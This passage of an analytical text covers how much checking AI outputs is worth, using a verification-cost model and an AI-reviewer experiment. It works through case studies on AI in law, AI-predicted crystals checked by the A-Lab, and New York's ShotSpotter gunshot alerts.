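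If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to unwind once it has escaped, *q*∗ is 5/590, or 0.85 per cent. An analyst whose AI system makes errors less often than that shouldn't check at all. Otherwise she should check for

*t* = *k* ln(*q*/*q*∗) minutes.

The stopping point *q*∗ depends on how hard errors are to find and how much they cost, not on *q*. With a better AI system, the analyst starts closer to the stopping point and reaches it sooner, but she stops at the same point. The table applies Lijo's formulas to these costs. The last column gives the total cost of checking, repairs and later damage.

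| Drafts that contain an error | Best checking time | Drafts that go out with an error | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% | 25.8 minutes |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% | 18.3 minutes |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% | 9.5 minutes |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% | 5.9 minutes |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% | 3.0 minutes |

An employer who buys a better AI system will therefore get faster work but not fewer undetected errors, until the system is good enough to use unchecked. The employer could reduce undetected errors by making errors easier to find. If the system linked every figure to its line in the filing, and this halved *k*, *q*∗ would fall to 0.42 per cent. At an error rate of 10 per cent, the analyst would also finish checking in 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3.

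Higher stakes justify a longer check, but the added time is small compared with the added loss. If a missed error would waste 6,000 minutes instead of 600, the analyst should read for about 12 minutes longer.

### The price of misjudging the AI system

Suppose 10 per cent of drafts contain an error, but the analyst believes that only 1 per cent do. She therefore reads each draft for less than a minute, and her timesheet shows about 12 minutes saved per draft. But 8.5 per cent of her briefs now go out with an error, ten times as many as before, and the extra errors later take up about 46 minutes per draft. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft.

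Lijo shows that believing the system to be *m* times more reliable than it is costs

*k*(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes,

or 6.7*k* when *m* is 10. This assumes that the true error rate is high enough for the analyst to do some checking despite her mistake. For tenfold over-trust, that means above 8.5 per cent with these costs. At lower error rates she doesn't check at all, and her loss is smaller.

The same formula applies when the analyst trusts the draft too little. If the true rate is 5 per cent and she believes it is 50 per cent, *m* is one tenth and the loss is 1.4*k*, or 7 minutes. She spends 11.5 minutes more than she should on checking but recovers 4.5 of them by catching more errors. An analyst who can't tell whether she trusts the draft too much or too little should therefore lean towards distrust, as the weld manager did when she doubted the vendor's figures.

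### What happens when the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that a draft contains at most one error that matters, that a repaired draft is sound, and that the analyst never mistakes a correct figure for a wrong one. She aims to minimise the average number of minutes spent, including those other people spend later. She decides in advance how long to read and reads for that long even if she finds an error early.

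Lijo relaxed two of these conditions. If she stops at the first error she finds, slightly more briefs go out with errors when the AI system is better. The share is 0.60 per cent when 30 per cent of drafts contain an error, and 0.84 per cent when 2 per cent do. This is because she now applies the 0.85 per cent limit only to drafts in which she has found no errors, and a better system produces more of those.

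Lijo also lets the chance of finding an error in the next minute rise or fall as the reading goes on. The logarithmic formula then no longer holds, and the share of errors that escape varies with *q*. But he proves that, however the chance of finding an error depends on reading time, an analyst who overrates the system still never spends longer on a draft than one who judges it correctly, and never lets fewer errors through.

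The assumption of a single error probably matters more in practice. Real drafts can contain several related mistakes, and Lijo acknowledges that reviewers find them in batches and that a repair can be incomplete. The assumption that searching never ends also fails for a short document. An analyst with nine figures to compare can compare all nine and need not miss a wrong one.

### An experiment with AI reviewers

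Lijo tested parts of the model on AI systems that reviewed other AI systems' drafts. Each draft gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies for the quarter ending in June 2026, from filings made after the AI systems' training data was collected. He either left a draft correct or planted one wrong figure, such as a year-to-date total or a number with two digits swapped. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's statement at a time, so nine lookups covered the whole draft.

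The prompt counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. A full check therefore took 27 minutes and was better than no check when the error rate was above 4.5 per cent (27/600). The main run had 540 separate sessions. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and the analysis beforehand but didn't file them with an outside registry.

In one part of the experiment, he set the number of lookups himself. Reviewers caught 32 per cent of the planted errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. In another part, covering 120 reviews, the prompt gave the true error rate and the reviewer decided how much to check. The average number of lookups rose with the error rate, as the model predicts, but in 96 per cent of reviews the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 per cent, three quarters made none. At 5 per cent, just over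 half made all nine, and at 10 per cent and above, all of them did.

All-or-nothing checking makes sense only if a partial check is useless, but here a single lookup caught a third of the errors. At an error rate of 5 per cent, one lookup would have taken 3 minutes and left about 20 minutes of expected damage, roughly 4 minutes better than the full check, so the reviewers lost little by ignoring this option. Because a full check caught every error, the experiment couldn't test whether escaped errors stay at *q*∗ as the AI system improves.

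Lijo then gave the reviewer a track record with a false error rate of 3 per cent, when 30 per cent of the 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. The reviewer checked about 7 fewer of the 9 figures than when given the true rate for the same drafts. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none at the true rate. Based on the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of damage.

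At a 3 per cent error rate, skipping the full check made sense, because the expected damage was 18 minutes and the check took 27. The harm came because that rate was false. Every reviewer that looked at a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it. In 40 further reviews, Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified. In 26 of them, the reviewer called the 3 per cent figure unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5 per cent of the briefs still went out wrong. A company that configures such a reviewer would do better to leave out a doubtful error rate than to add a warning about it.

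None of this shows how people check. The prompt told the reviewer what a lookup and an error cost, and the reviewer often wrote out the comparison before deciding. A human analyst rarely knows either number and can get tired or bored. Lijo also cites research on visual search in which people often missed rare items, which his model doesn't allow for. Experiments on people, covered in a later section, are needed to find out whether people respond to a stated error rate in the same way.

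The study is also small, used one reviewer model, and relied on planted errors. The cheaper model that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs. Checking its work with the stronger model cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs alone, and found nothing to correct. At these stakes the review could have been skipped, although knowing that takes a run of clean audits. Claude helped Lijo prepare the paper, so a replication by another group with other models would be useful.

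### Why accuracy doesn't settle whether to use an AI system

Lijo's analyst has already decided to use the draft. In *95% is Not All You Need*, the economists Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans consider the earlier decision of whether to use an AI system at all. They argue that a system's value depends on the cost of verification, the cost of a wrong decision and the other sources of information available, as well as its accuracy, so passing a level such as 95 per cent doesn't by itself make it worth using.

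Fong's slides, *95% Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, describe a model in which a decision-maker must pick one of several possible answers or decline and receive nothing. An AI system always gives an answer and cannot detect its own errors. An older statistical method finds the correct answer less often, but returns nothing when it fails. The decision-maker can also pay to verify an answer with certainty.

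Suppose a right answer earns a user $10 and a wrong one costs her $1,000. The AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. The statistical method answers only 70 per cent of the time but is always right when it does. Both are free. Acting on the AI system's answers unchecked loses her $40.50 on average, while using the statistical method earns her $7. If verification costs $1, checking every AI answer earns her $8.50, because she doesn't act on answers that fail the check. If verification costs $12, a check costs more than a right answer is worth, and she should not use the AI system, even though it gives right answers more often. If a wrong answer cost only $10, using the AI system unchecked would earn her $9.

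The example depends on a statistical method that can detect when it has no answer and an AI system that can't. Fong lists this difference among the model's simplifying assumptions, along with perfect human verification. An AI system that could reliably flag its own doubtful answers would gain much of the statistical method's advantage.

Bryan and Gans (2026), in *Training AI for When Humans Will Use It*, conclude that training a system for the highest overall accuracy is generally not the best way to serve users who will combine its predictions with their own checks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, adds that an organisation can't decide when to verify from a single benchmark score, and that providers should report performance by type of task. In Lijo's terms, the analyst needs *q* for briefs like hers, since an average over other work could easily be several times too high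 or too low.

### When the checker doesn't bear the damage

Lijo's analyst counts an escaped error as her own loss even if a colleague has to deal with it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) drop that assumption in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI system and accept the result unchecked, or give it to the system and verify the result. She chooses the option that is best for her, and her employer bears the consequences.

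In one set of illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI system 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to her employer. Each unit of effort she spends takes 1 unit from her payoff and 0.3 from her employer's. If she can't spot the system's errors and the task takes 3 units of effort, she delegates it, because she saves 3 units and loses 1.4 from the lower chance of success. Her employer saves 0.9 and loses 2.6.

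A better AI system can make this worse. A colleague who needs only 1 unit of effort to do the task would do it herself, because she would lose 1.4 by delegating. If the system's success rate rises to 70 per cent, she would lose only 0.7, so she delegates. The employer saves 0.3 but loses 1.3, so the improvement leaves it worse off. This happens even though no one in the example is lazy or mistaken about the system. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the system's accuracy makes such losses more common.

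In the basic model, the worker's gain is proportional to the share of work she delegates, so she delegates everything or nothing, which makes these switches abrupt. A small improvement in her ability to check can push her to delegate before she checks well enough for her employer. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises steeply with the share delegated, the switch becomes gradual, but the conflict between worker and employer remains.

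Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the expert panel on every condition in 44.7 per cent of cases when working alone and in 39.5 per cent with the AI system's help. The system alone did so in 36.8 per cent. Its help cut the clinician's time per case by about a third. By the model's formula, the clinician caught only about 9 per cent of the system's errors, despite spending most of the remaining time on verification. They present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model to data, and 38 cases from one person can't test the model.

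An employer who can observe checking can pay for it, which makes workers in the model verify more. Where customers can't observe checking, the fear of losing them may also lead a firm to check more. Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model firms that resell AI answers to customers who leave after one false answer. In their model, a firm that places no value on future business does no checking. Other firms check more when errors would be especially harmful to a larger share of their customers, such as those seeking legal or medical answers.

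### The lawyer's duty to check

Professional rules can leave workers no choice about checking. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that lawyers' duties of honesty to the court oblige them to verify whatever an AI system produces. On this argument, any gain in efficiency is matched by a greater need to verify, so the net value of using AI is often negligible. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review. He cites a finding that even tools built for law firms gave false information between 17 and 33 per cent of the time.

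Checking every AI output limits how much time AI can save, and the limit depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work. Lijo calculates it for GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, where an expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one. If experts review every output, they can work at most 3.7 times faster, even when the AI drafts instantly. That gain isn't negligible, but it is far below the hundredfold gain in OpenAI's announcement.

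The saving disappears when checking takes as long as the original work. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) identifies omissions as errors that take this long to check for. A lawyer can look up a cited case to see whether it exists, but if the draft omits a controlling case, nothing in the draft shows that it is missing, and she can find it only by redoing the research. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most plausible for legal research, where omissions matter most, and much less plausible for a document whose errors are all visible on the page. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly divides work by stakes, with light verification for minor tasks and heavy verification for core legal work.

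*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes. It adds that lawyers already have to check junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The objection about data is fair, though the critique offers no timings for legal research either. A practitioner replied in the comments that invented cases create a new burden, because it can take a long time to confirm that a case doesn't exist.

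The critique also accuses Yuvaraj of assuming that the technology will not change. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) gives him some support, since it found that the rate of false legal citations did not consistently fall across eight generations of ChatGPT. Automated checking might still make verification cheaper, but the best system in that study scored only 68.8 per cent on F1, a measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The hardest errors to detect were misrepresentations of what a real case decided.

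Williams describes a 2024 American Bar Association opinion under which how much a lawyer should verify AI output depends on the tool and the task, and she may do less if earlier testing gives her a reasonable basis for relying on the results. In 2026, New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges can apply. The rule requires anyone filing a document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases.

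To match her checking to the risk, a lawyer needs to know how often her tool fails at the task, how serious the failures are and how easily she would notice them. These are roughly Lijo's *q*, *C* and *k*. Williams finds that nobody has measured them adequately for legal work, so the lawyer must either verify everything or accept a risk she can't estimate. If she has only used a tool to summarise short documents, she has little evidence of how well it argues from long ones. If she has to guess, Lijo's formula implies that it is better to assume the tool is worse than it seems.

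## Laboratory tests of materials predicted by AI

A chemist who wants to check a predicted material usually has to make it. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions from GNoME, an AI system that proposes new inorganic crystals, such as oxides, salts and alloys. GNoME proposed 2.2 million structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them would be stable. *Jiritsuteki kagaku hakken no jidai* (2026), a Japanese-language book on autonomous science, reports that outside laboratories have made 736 of those 380,000, or about one in 500. This fraction is not a success rate, because it doesn't account for how many of the structures anyone tried to make.

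Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the cost of producing a scientific idea is approaching zero, while the cost of physically testing one will stay high without major investment in laboratories. They therefore expect methods that rank ideas before an expensive test to become very valuable. Several such methods already exist for predicted crystals, and a dispute over a robotic laboratory in Berkeley gives some evidence of how reliable each one is.

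### From a calculation to a powder

A compound is stable if it can't lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds of the same elements. Predictions like GNoME's rely on density functional theory, which calculates a crystal's energy from the behaviour of its electrons. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, note that such a calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for stability. Trying to make the compound can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result.

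The calculation describes a perfect crystal at absolute zero. *Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) points out that many compounds that pass this test are hard to make, while some compounds found in nature fail it.

On the day DeepMind announced GNoME, a team in Berkeley announced the A-Lab, a faster way to make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab's robots mix powders, heat them and measure what comes out. The team took its targets from the Materials Project, an older database of computed compounds, and cross-checked their stability against DeepMind's data. It started with 432 candidates that were missing from several experimental sources. Of these, 146 looked stable in air, and the team chose 58 whose ingredients were easy to get.

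Software trained on published recipes suggested up to five ways to make each target. The furnaces held each mixture at its final temperature for four hours, and an X-ray machine then scanned the product for eight minutes. If the software estimated that the target made up half of the powder or less, another algorithm proposed a new recipe. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. The team first reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, or 71 per cent, according to Chemistry World.

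### What a diffraction pattern can establish

The regular layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly at certain angles, so a scan of a powder produces a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which elements occupy which positions. To interpret a scan using Rietveld refinement, an analyst proposes a structure, calculates the peaks it would produce, and adjusts details such as the spacing until the calculated and measured patterns agree as closely as possible.

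A good fit shows that the proposed structure is compatible with the scan, but other structures may fit equally well. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials, including leftover ingredients and likely by-products, explain the scan less well. Measuring which elements the powder contains isn't enough to rule these out, because the measurement gives only an average across any mixture.

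The hardest cases involve disorder. In an ordered crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the two metals occupy separate sites, while in a disordered one they share sites at random, and the result may be just a blend of two familiar compounds. Stability databases contain only ordered crystals because the calculation requires each site to hold a single element. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of compounds already known in disordered form, so the claim to have made something new depended on showing that the atoms were ordered.

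A scan can sometimes show this. The predicted form of Mg₃NiO₄ should produce an additional peak at about 21 degrees, and Leeman and colleagues found none in the A-Lab's pattern. The spacing also exactly matched what they would expect from a three-to-one blend of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years.

The ordered and disordered forms of a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen have almost identical calculated X-ray diffraction patterns, because tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost equally. Any X-ray scan therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and repeating it doesn't help distinguish the two forms.

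The A-Lab's software had little training in making such distinctions. Szymanski and colleagues used eight scans of one compound, a lithium manganese oxide, to train the program that performed the refinements, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. When the automatic fit was poor and the team suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target and counted a good fit as a success. Leeman and colleagues object that this changes the prediction to match the result.

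### The dispute over the A-Lab's results

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the results soon after they appeared. In March 2024, Leeman, Palgrave and colleagues published a reanalysis of 43 compounds, made up of the original 41 and two that the Berkeley team had made with human help. The Berkeley team had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes, and the reanalysis found at least one problem with 35 of those 36.

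The most common problem, in 24 cases, was that nothing in the data supported the predicted order. In 18 cases, the fit was too poor to establish the structure. In 8 cases, the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Three compounds were already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main record of crystals that chemists have made. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the 43 was new.

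In April 2024, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, two chemistry professors at the University of California, criticized GNoME itself. The Stack reports that they found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility" in a sample of the predictions. Many entries had metal atoms ordered in ways that are unlikely in reality, and many others had structures already listed in the ICSD. The Stack's article includes no response from DeepMind.

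Cheetham and Seshadri argue that a compound counts as a material only if it does something potentially useful, and nobody had shown this for any of the 384,870 compositions on GNoME's stable list. If nobody has a use for a compound, *V* is close to zero, and making it isn't worth the cost even if the prediction is almost certainly right.

In *Author Correction*, the Berkeley team's formal reply of January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues said they had meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reread the other 40 scans by hand, upheld 36 and declared 4 inconclusive, which left 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63 per cent. The paper's title, originally *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, now has "inorganic" in place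 of "novel".

The two teams still disagree about some of the scans. The Berkeley team has better evidence on whether a powder contains the target in some form, because it used its original measurements and reviewers assessed the new analysis. Leeman and colleagues had to recover their numbers from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. But the critics largely won the argument about novelty. The Berkeley team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so its 63 per cent measures how often the robots made roughly what the team asked for. A company looking for materials nobody has made before can't use that figure as *p*.

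The reanalysis also needed no new experiments. Leeman and colleagues overturned the main claim by rereading published scans and looking up known compounds, checks the original team could have made before publication.

### A check for disorder before synthesis

Disorder is common enough to deserve its own check. Jakob and colleagues examined 219,719 structures in the ICSD and found that 47 per cent were disordered. The proportion rises with the number of elements in the compound, and similar elements are the most likely to share a site.

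The researchers then trained a neural network to predict disorder from a compound's formula. It was right for 90 per cent of known crystals that it hadn't seen in training, compared with 75 per cent for a simpler rule based on pairs of elements and 65 per cent for labelling every crystal "ordered". After they applied the method to databases of predicted compounds, the University of Bayreuth announced that the vast majority of materials in one database could have markedly different properties in practice than predicted. That conclusion assumes that the network works about as well on hypothetical compounds as on known ones, which only laboratories can test.

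Di Gianluca, Niedel and colleagues at the University of Florida repeatedly got disordered products when they tried to make predicted superconductors. They have since begun a survey, described in *From Database to Diffractometer*, in which they try to synthesise a varied set of compounds from three databases. They often trace the failures to competing disordered forms or to gaps in the databases' coverage of rival compounds. Their summary describes successes and failures but doesn't count them, so the A-Lab's 36 out of 57 remains the more useful figure, despite its loose definition of success.

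The table lists the available checks in the order a laboratory would normally use them. The A-Lab's figures come from Szymanski and colleagues, who report times but no prices.

| Check | What it can show | Time | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed stability | Whether a perfect, ordered crystal would break up | Hours | Suspect for 3 of the A-Lab's 57 targets |
| Disorder model | Whether the atoms are likely to mix | Negligible | Wrong for 10% of known crystals |
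| Robotic synthesis | Whether a recipe produces the target | About 21 recipes a day | 70% of recipes failed; equipment fault rate about 3.9% |
| Automated diffraction | Whether a proposed structure fits the scan | 8 minutes per scan | 4 of 40 reported successes inconclusive when reread |
| Expert crystallography | Which structure explains the scan best | No figure | No figure, and two expert teams disagreed |

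One failed recipe is only weak evidence that a compound can't exist. Suppose a compound that can exist forms in 30 per cent of attempts, the A-Lab's average for all recipes, and one that can't exist never forms. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.7, which lowers *p* from 50 to 41 per cent. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the average includes recipes for targets that never formed.

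Further failures add less evidence if the recipes fail for the same reason. The A-Lab had 72 possible combinations of ingredients and temperatures for making one calcium titanium nickel phosphate, but every set of ingredients formed one of two groups of intermediate products, and both groups then stopped reacting. After the lab had tried one recipe that led to each group, the others would have given the same evidence. The A-Lab's software detects such overlaps and skips recipes whose outcome it can infer, which can cut the number of experiments by up to 80 per cent.

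### Pricing the checks for one compound

Suppose an AI claims that a compound of four elements will form in an ordered structure, and a battery company can use the compound only in that form. If the claim is true and the company develops the compound, it gains $20,000 (*V*). If the compound is disordered and the company develops it anyway, it wastes $60,000 on device tests (*D*). The company should therefore proceed without further checks only if *p* is above 0.75.

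These amounts and the costs of the checks are invented. A robotic campaign of about ten recipes costs $4,000, and a crystallographer charges $1,000 to examine the scans. The company pays for both together. The starting *p* is 0.2, on the assumption that four in five such compounds are disordered.

Two other inputs come from published results. The disorder model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a rate used here for both ordered and disordered compounds. If the ordered compound can exist, the campaign makes it 63 per cent of the time, which is the A-Lab's success rate under its looser definition of success. The crystallographer never mistakes a disordered crystal for an ordered one, so the campaign and the expert together are worth *p* × 0.63 × $20,000.

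| Disorder model's prediction | *p* | Value of synthesis and expert reading | Net of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model not used | 0.20 | $2,520 | −$2,480 |
| Disordered | 0.03 | $340 | −$4,660 |
| Ordered | 0.69 | $8,720 | $3,720 |

Synthesis is worth buying only when *p* is above 0.40, so the company should not buy it without first running the disorder model. If the model predicts order, which it does 26 per cent of the time, the company should buy synthesis. On average, running the model is worth about $970 to the company, even though its only input is the compound's formula.

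If the model predicts disorder, synthesis isn't worth buying under a wide range of assumptions. Only 35 per cent of the crystals that Jakob and colleagues used to train and test their model were disordered. Even if this compound's starting risk of disorder were that low, a prediction of disorder would lower *p* to 0.17. The company should ignore the prediction only if it was already more than about 86 per cent sure that the compound would be ordered.

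Model errors more easily undermine a prediction of order. If the model were wrong about new compounds more than about 28 per cent of the time, *p* would stay below 0.40 even after a favourable prediction. The company would then leave the compound alone whatever the model predicted, so the model would be worth nothing.

Even at the original *p* of 0.03 after a prediction of disorder, synthesis would pay for itself if success were worth more than about $294,000. It might also pay if the company could use the disordered form. Jakob and colleagues note that some disordered oxides are promising battery materials, but a company interested in those would be testing a different claim.

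### When to reread the scan

Suppose the model predicts order and the company pays for the robots but not for the crystallographer. The software reports that the target has formed. If it is equally likely to report this for the disordered form and the ordered one, *p* stays at 0.69. That is below 0.75, so the company sets the compound aside. It would have done the same if the robots had failed, so the $4,000 campaign is worth nothing without an expert.

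After the software reports success, having a crystallographer read the result is worth 0.69 × $20,000, or about $13,800, and costs $1,000. Trying another recipe costs about $400 but is worth nothing if the same software reads the result, so the company should pay the crystallographer instead.

This assumes that a scan can distinguish order from disorder. The company can check this before making anything by comparing the calculated patterns of both forms. For the magnesium–nickel oxide, the missing peak would distinguish them. For the tin–antimony compound, neither the robots nor an expert could distinguish the two forms from the scans, so the company shouldn't start the campaign until it has another technique that can.

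Paying for another synthesis is better than paying to reanalyse the existing scans when the target is missing from the powder or too impure to analyse. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 targets that the A-Lab failed to make. The Berkeley team retried these 11 by hand. They heated six to higher temperatures, and reground the other five and reheated them for longer. Each method produced one more of the target compounds.

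### When to diagnose a failed experiment

After a failed experiment, a laboratory can run the next one immediately or first find out what went wrong. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats diagnosis as an action with its own downsides, which include the resources it uses, its risks and any change it makes to the sample. The paper distinguishes the conditions the system ordered from the conditions that actually occurred and from what the instruments observed. A low score alone can't show whether the recipe was a poor choice or the robots didn't carry it out as intended.

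The A-Lab's attempts to make a calcium chromium phosphate illustrate the difference. All of them failed, so the team measured the elements in one of the products. The mixture should have contained 0.66 phosphorus atoms for each metal atom, but the product contained only 0.37. Much of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace, so the experiment provided little evidence about whether the compound could form from the intended mixture.

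Suppose the next recipe costs $400 and uses the same phosphorus source, and the chemist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that evaporation will ruin it. If a diagnosis would reveal the problem and lead her to cancel the run, it saves $240 on average. She should pay $100 for it, but not $300. If the diagnosis would use up a sample she still needs, its price should include the cost of making another.

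If the next experiment took months of manual work and cost $20,000, the same diagnosis would be worth $12,000. A laboratory with quick, cheap experiments therefore has less reason to diagnose each failure. The A-Lab now works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, so running the next recipe will often be the better choice there.

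The same reasoning doesn't apply to reported successes. A false success can end the search for a better recipe and lead the company to start device tests that cost far more than another run. Faster robots don't reduce that loss, and they produce false successes more quickly if the same software reads every scan.

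## Police visits to check automated gunshot alerts in New York

ShotSpotter is a commercial system that listens for gunfire through microphones on streetlights and buildings. SoundThinking, which sells it, has more than 2,000 of these sensors in New York. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024), when the sensors pick up a bang, software classifies the sound and locates its source. A company employee then listens to the recording, studies the sound wave, and confirms or corrects the classification, ideally within a minute. Reviewers dismiss most sounds at this point. If the reviewer thinks the sound was gunfire, the police receive an alert and officers drive to the location.

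The claim is that someone has just fired a gun in a particular place. The employee's review is the first check, and the police visit is the verification. Officers can't repeat a gunshot the way a laboratory can repeat a failed recipe, so they look for evidence of it, such as shell casings, a victim or a witness.

A police visit is a response to a possible shooting as well as a check on the alert. Officers who find a wounded person can help at once, so the police would have reason to go even if they were already certain that someone had fired a gun. An inspector's report on a weld, by contrast, is worth something only if it changes what the manager does next.

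### What the auditors counted

The comptroller is New York's chief financial officer and audits the city's agencies. His auditors wanted to know how much time officers spent on alerts that came to nothing, which the New York Police Department (NYPD) doesn't track. Police records gave the arrival time and result for each alert but not when the officers finished, so the auditors took the finishing times from a public dataset and matched the two sets of records by hand for June 2023.

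The police received 940 alerts that month. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 to be unfounded, meaning something else, such as firecrackers, had made the noise. They couldn't confirm the other 771 either way. Visits for unconfirmed alerts took 32 minutes on average and visits for unfounded ones took 20, for a total of 426.9 hours.

These times are approximate because they end when the police dispatcher learns the result, and the officers may have left before then or stayed afterwards. The total also excludes the drive, which took about three minutes and would add roughly a tenth.

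Officers confirmed 13 per cent of alerts as shootings in June, close to the average for the longer period that the auditors sampled. The comptroller's office has given two different lengths for that period. Its 2024 press release says that officers investigated 7,262 alerts in eight months without confirming a shooting, while New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025) gives the same number for six months. The audit's monthly figures show that eight months is correct. July 2022, September 2022 and the first six months of 2023 had 8,317 alerts in total, of which 1,055 were confirmed as shootings and 7,262 were not. The six months of 2023 alone had 5,811 unconfirmed alerts.

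### When officers find nothing

The NYPD objects to judging the system by confirmed shootings. An alert counts as confirmed if officers find a weapon, casings, a victim, video or a witness, or if someone also reported the shooting to 911. A shot that missed everyone and left no casing can easily go unconfirmed. The police say later evidence sometimes confirms a shooting, but they don't record how often.

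Police visits are therefore an imperfect check on the alerts. If the officers' definite verdicts were all correct, the share of June's alerts that were real gunfire could be from 13 per cent (if all the unconfirmed alerts were false) to 95 per cent (if they were all real).

If half of the alerts, 470, were real, officers found proof of 122 and missed 348, so they classed 74 per cent of real alerts as "unconfirmed". They classed 90 per cent of false alerts the same way. An unconfirmed visit has a likelihood ratio of 0.82, so a half-hour search that finds no proof lowers the probability of gunfire only from 50 to 45 per cent.

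*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) reports that SoundThinking's website claimed 97 per cent accuracy for 2019 to 2021, and that nobody had independently tested this figure. New York's officers judged 5 per cent of June's alerts unfounded. If they were right, the system was less than 97 per cent accurate that month. But the comptroller's claim that 87 per cent of alerts were wrong also goes too far, because it counts every unconfirmed alert as false.

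The police can largely ignore this dispute when deciding whether to send a car. If a gunshot hurt nobody and left no evidence, officers have little to act on even though the alert was true. The chance of finding something useful, which is reasonably estimated at 13 per cent, matters more than the chance that someone fired a gun. The equivalent figure may be higher in Denver, where officers found casings after 6,672 of 25,217 alerts (26 per cent) between 2020 and June 2026, according to CBS News' *Denver's ShotSpotter gunshot detection system contract set to expire* (2026). Denver's alerts may be more accurate or its searches more thorough, but the counts don't distinguish between the two.

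The police respond that the sight of officers deters crime even when they find nothing, though they concede that the effect is hard to quantify.

### What a confirmed shooting must be worth

The visits that didn't confirm a shooting took 426.9 hours in total, or 3.5 hours for each of the 122 visits that did. If only one officer attends each alert, the visits are worthwhile when confirming a shooting is worth more to the city than 3.5 hours of an officer's other work. The audit doesn't report how many officers attended, but Topper and Ferrazares found an average of 3.35 in Chicago.

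| Officers at each visit | Officer-hours per confirmed shooting | Officer-hours per confirmed shooting with no 911 call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 25.9 |
| 3.35 (Chicago average) | 11.7 | 43.3 |

The last column is included because the police would have heard about most of these shootings without the alerts. Of the 122 shootings confirmed in June, 89 also led to a 911 call. In those cases, the alert could only bring officers sooner or to a more exact location. If all the benefit came from the other 33, each would have to be worth 12.9 hours of one officer's time.

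That is probably too high, because 911 calls would also have sent officers to some of the unconfirmed locations. The audit doesn't report how many unconfirmed alerts came with a call, and the police would need that number to work out what the alerts add. A study in Detroit found that ShotSpotter discouraged people from reporting gunshots, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter, may take a shot with a different* (2026). If New Yorkers respond the same way, people would have called 911 about some of the 33 shootings had the system not been there.

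Suppose an hour of an officer's time costs the city $100. With two officers at each visit, their time costs $700 per confirmed shooting, which seems a low price for finding a crime scene and perhaps a victim. A city that has already paid for the system should decide whether to answer an alert by weighing the benefit against only the cost of responding.

When the contract comes up for renewal, the cost of the subscription also matters. The last renewal cost $22 million for three years, or about $5,000 per confirmed shooting at June's rate, which brings the total to about $5,700 per confirmed shooting. If the city values a life at $10 million, the system would pay for itself by saving one life in every 1,750 confirmed shootings, or about one every 14 months.

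The system looks easy to justify on these numbers, but they are based on the assumptions that earlier arrival saves lives and that an hour of police time costs no more than an officer's wages.

### How much sooner officers arrive

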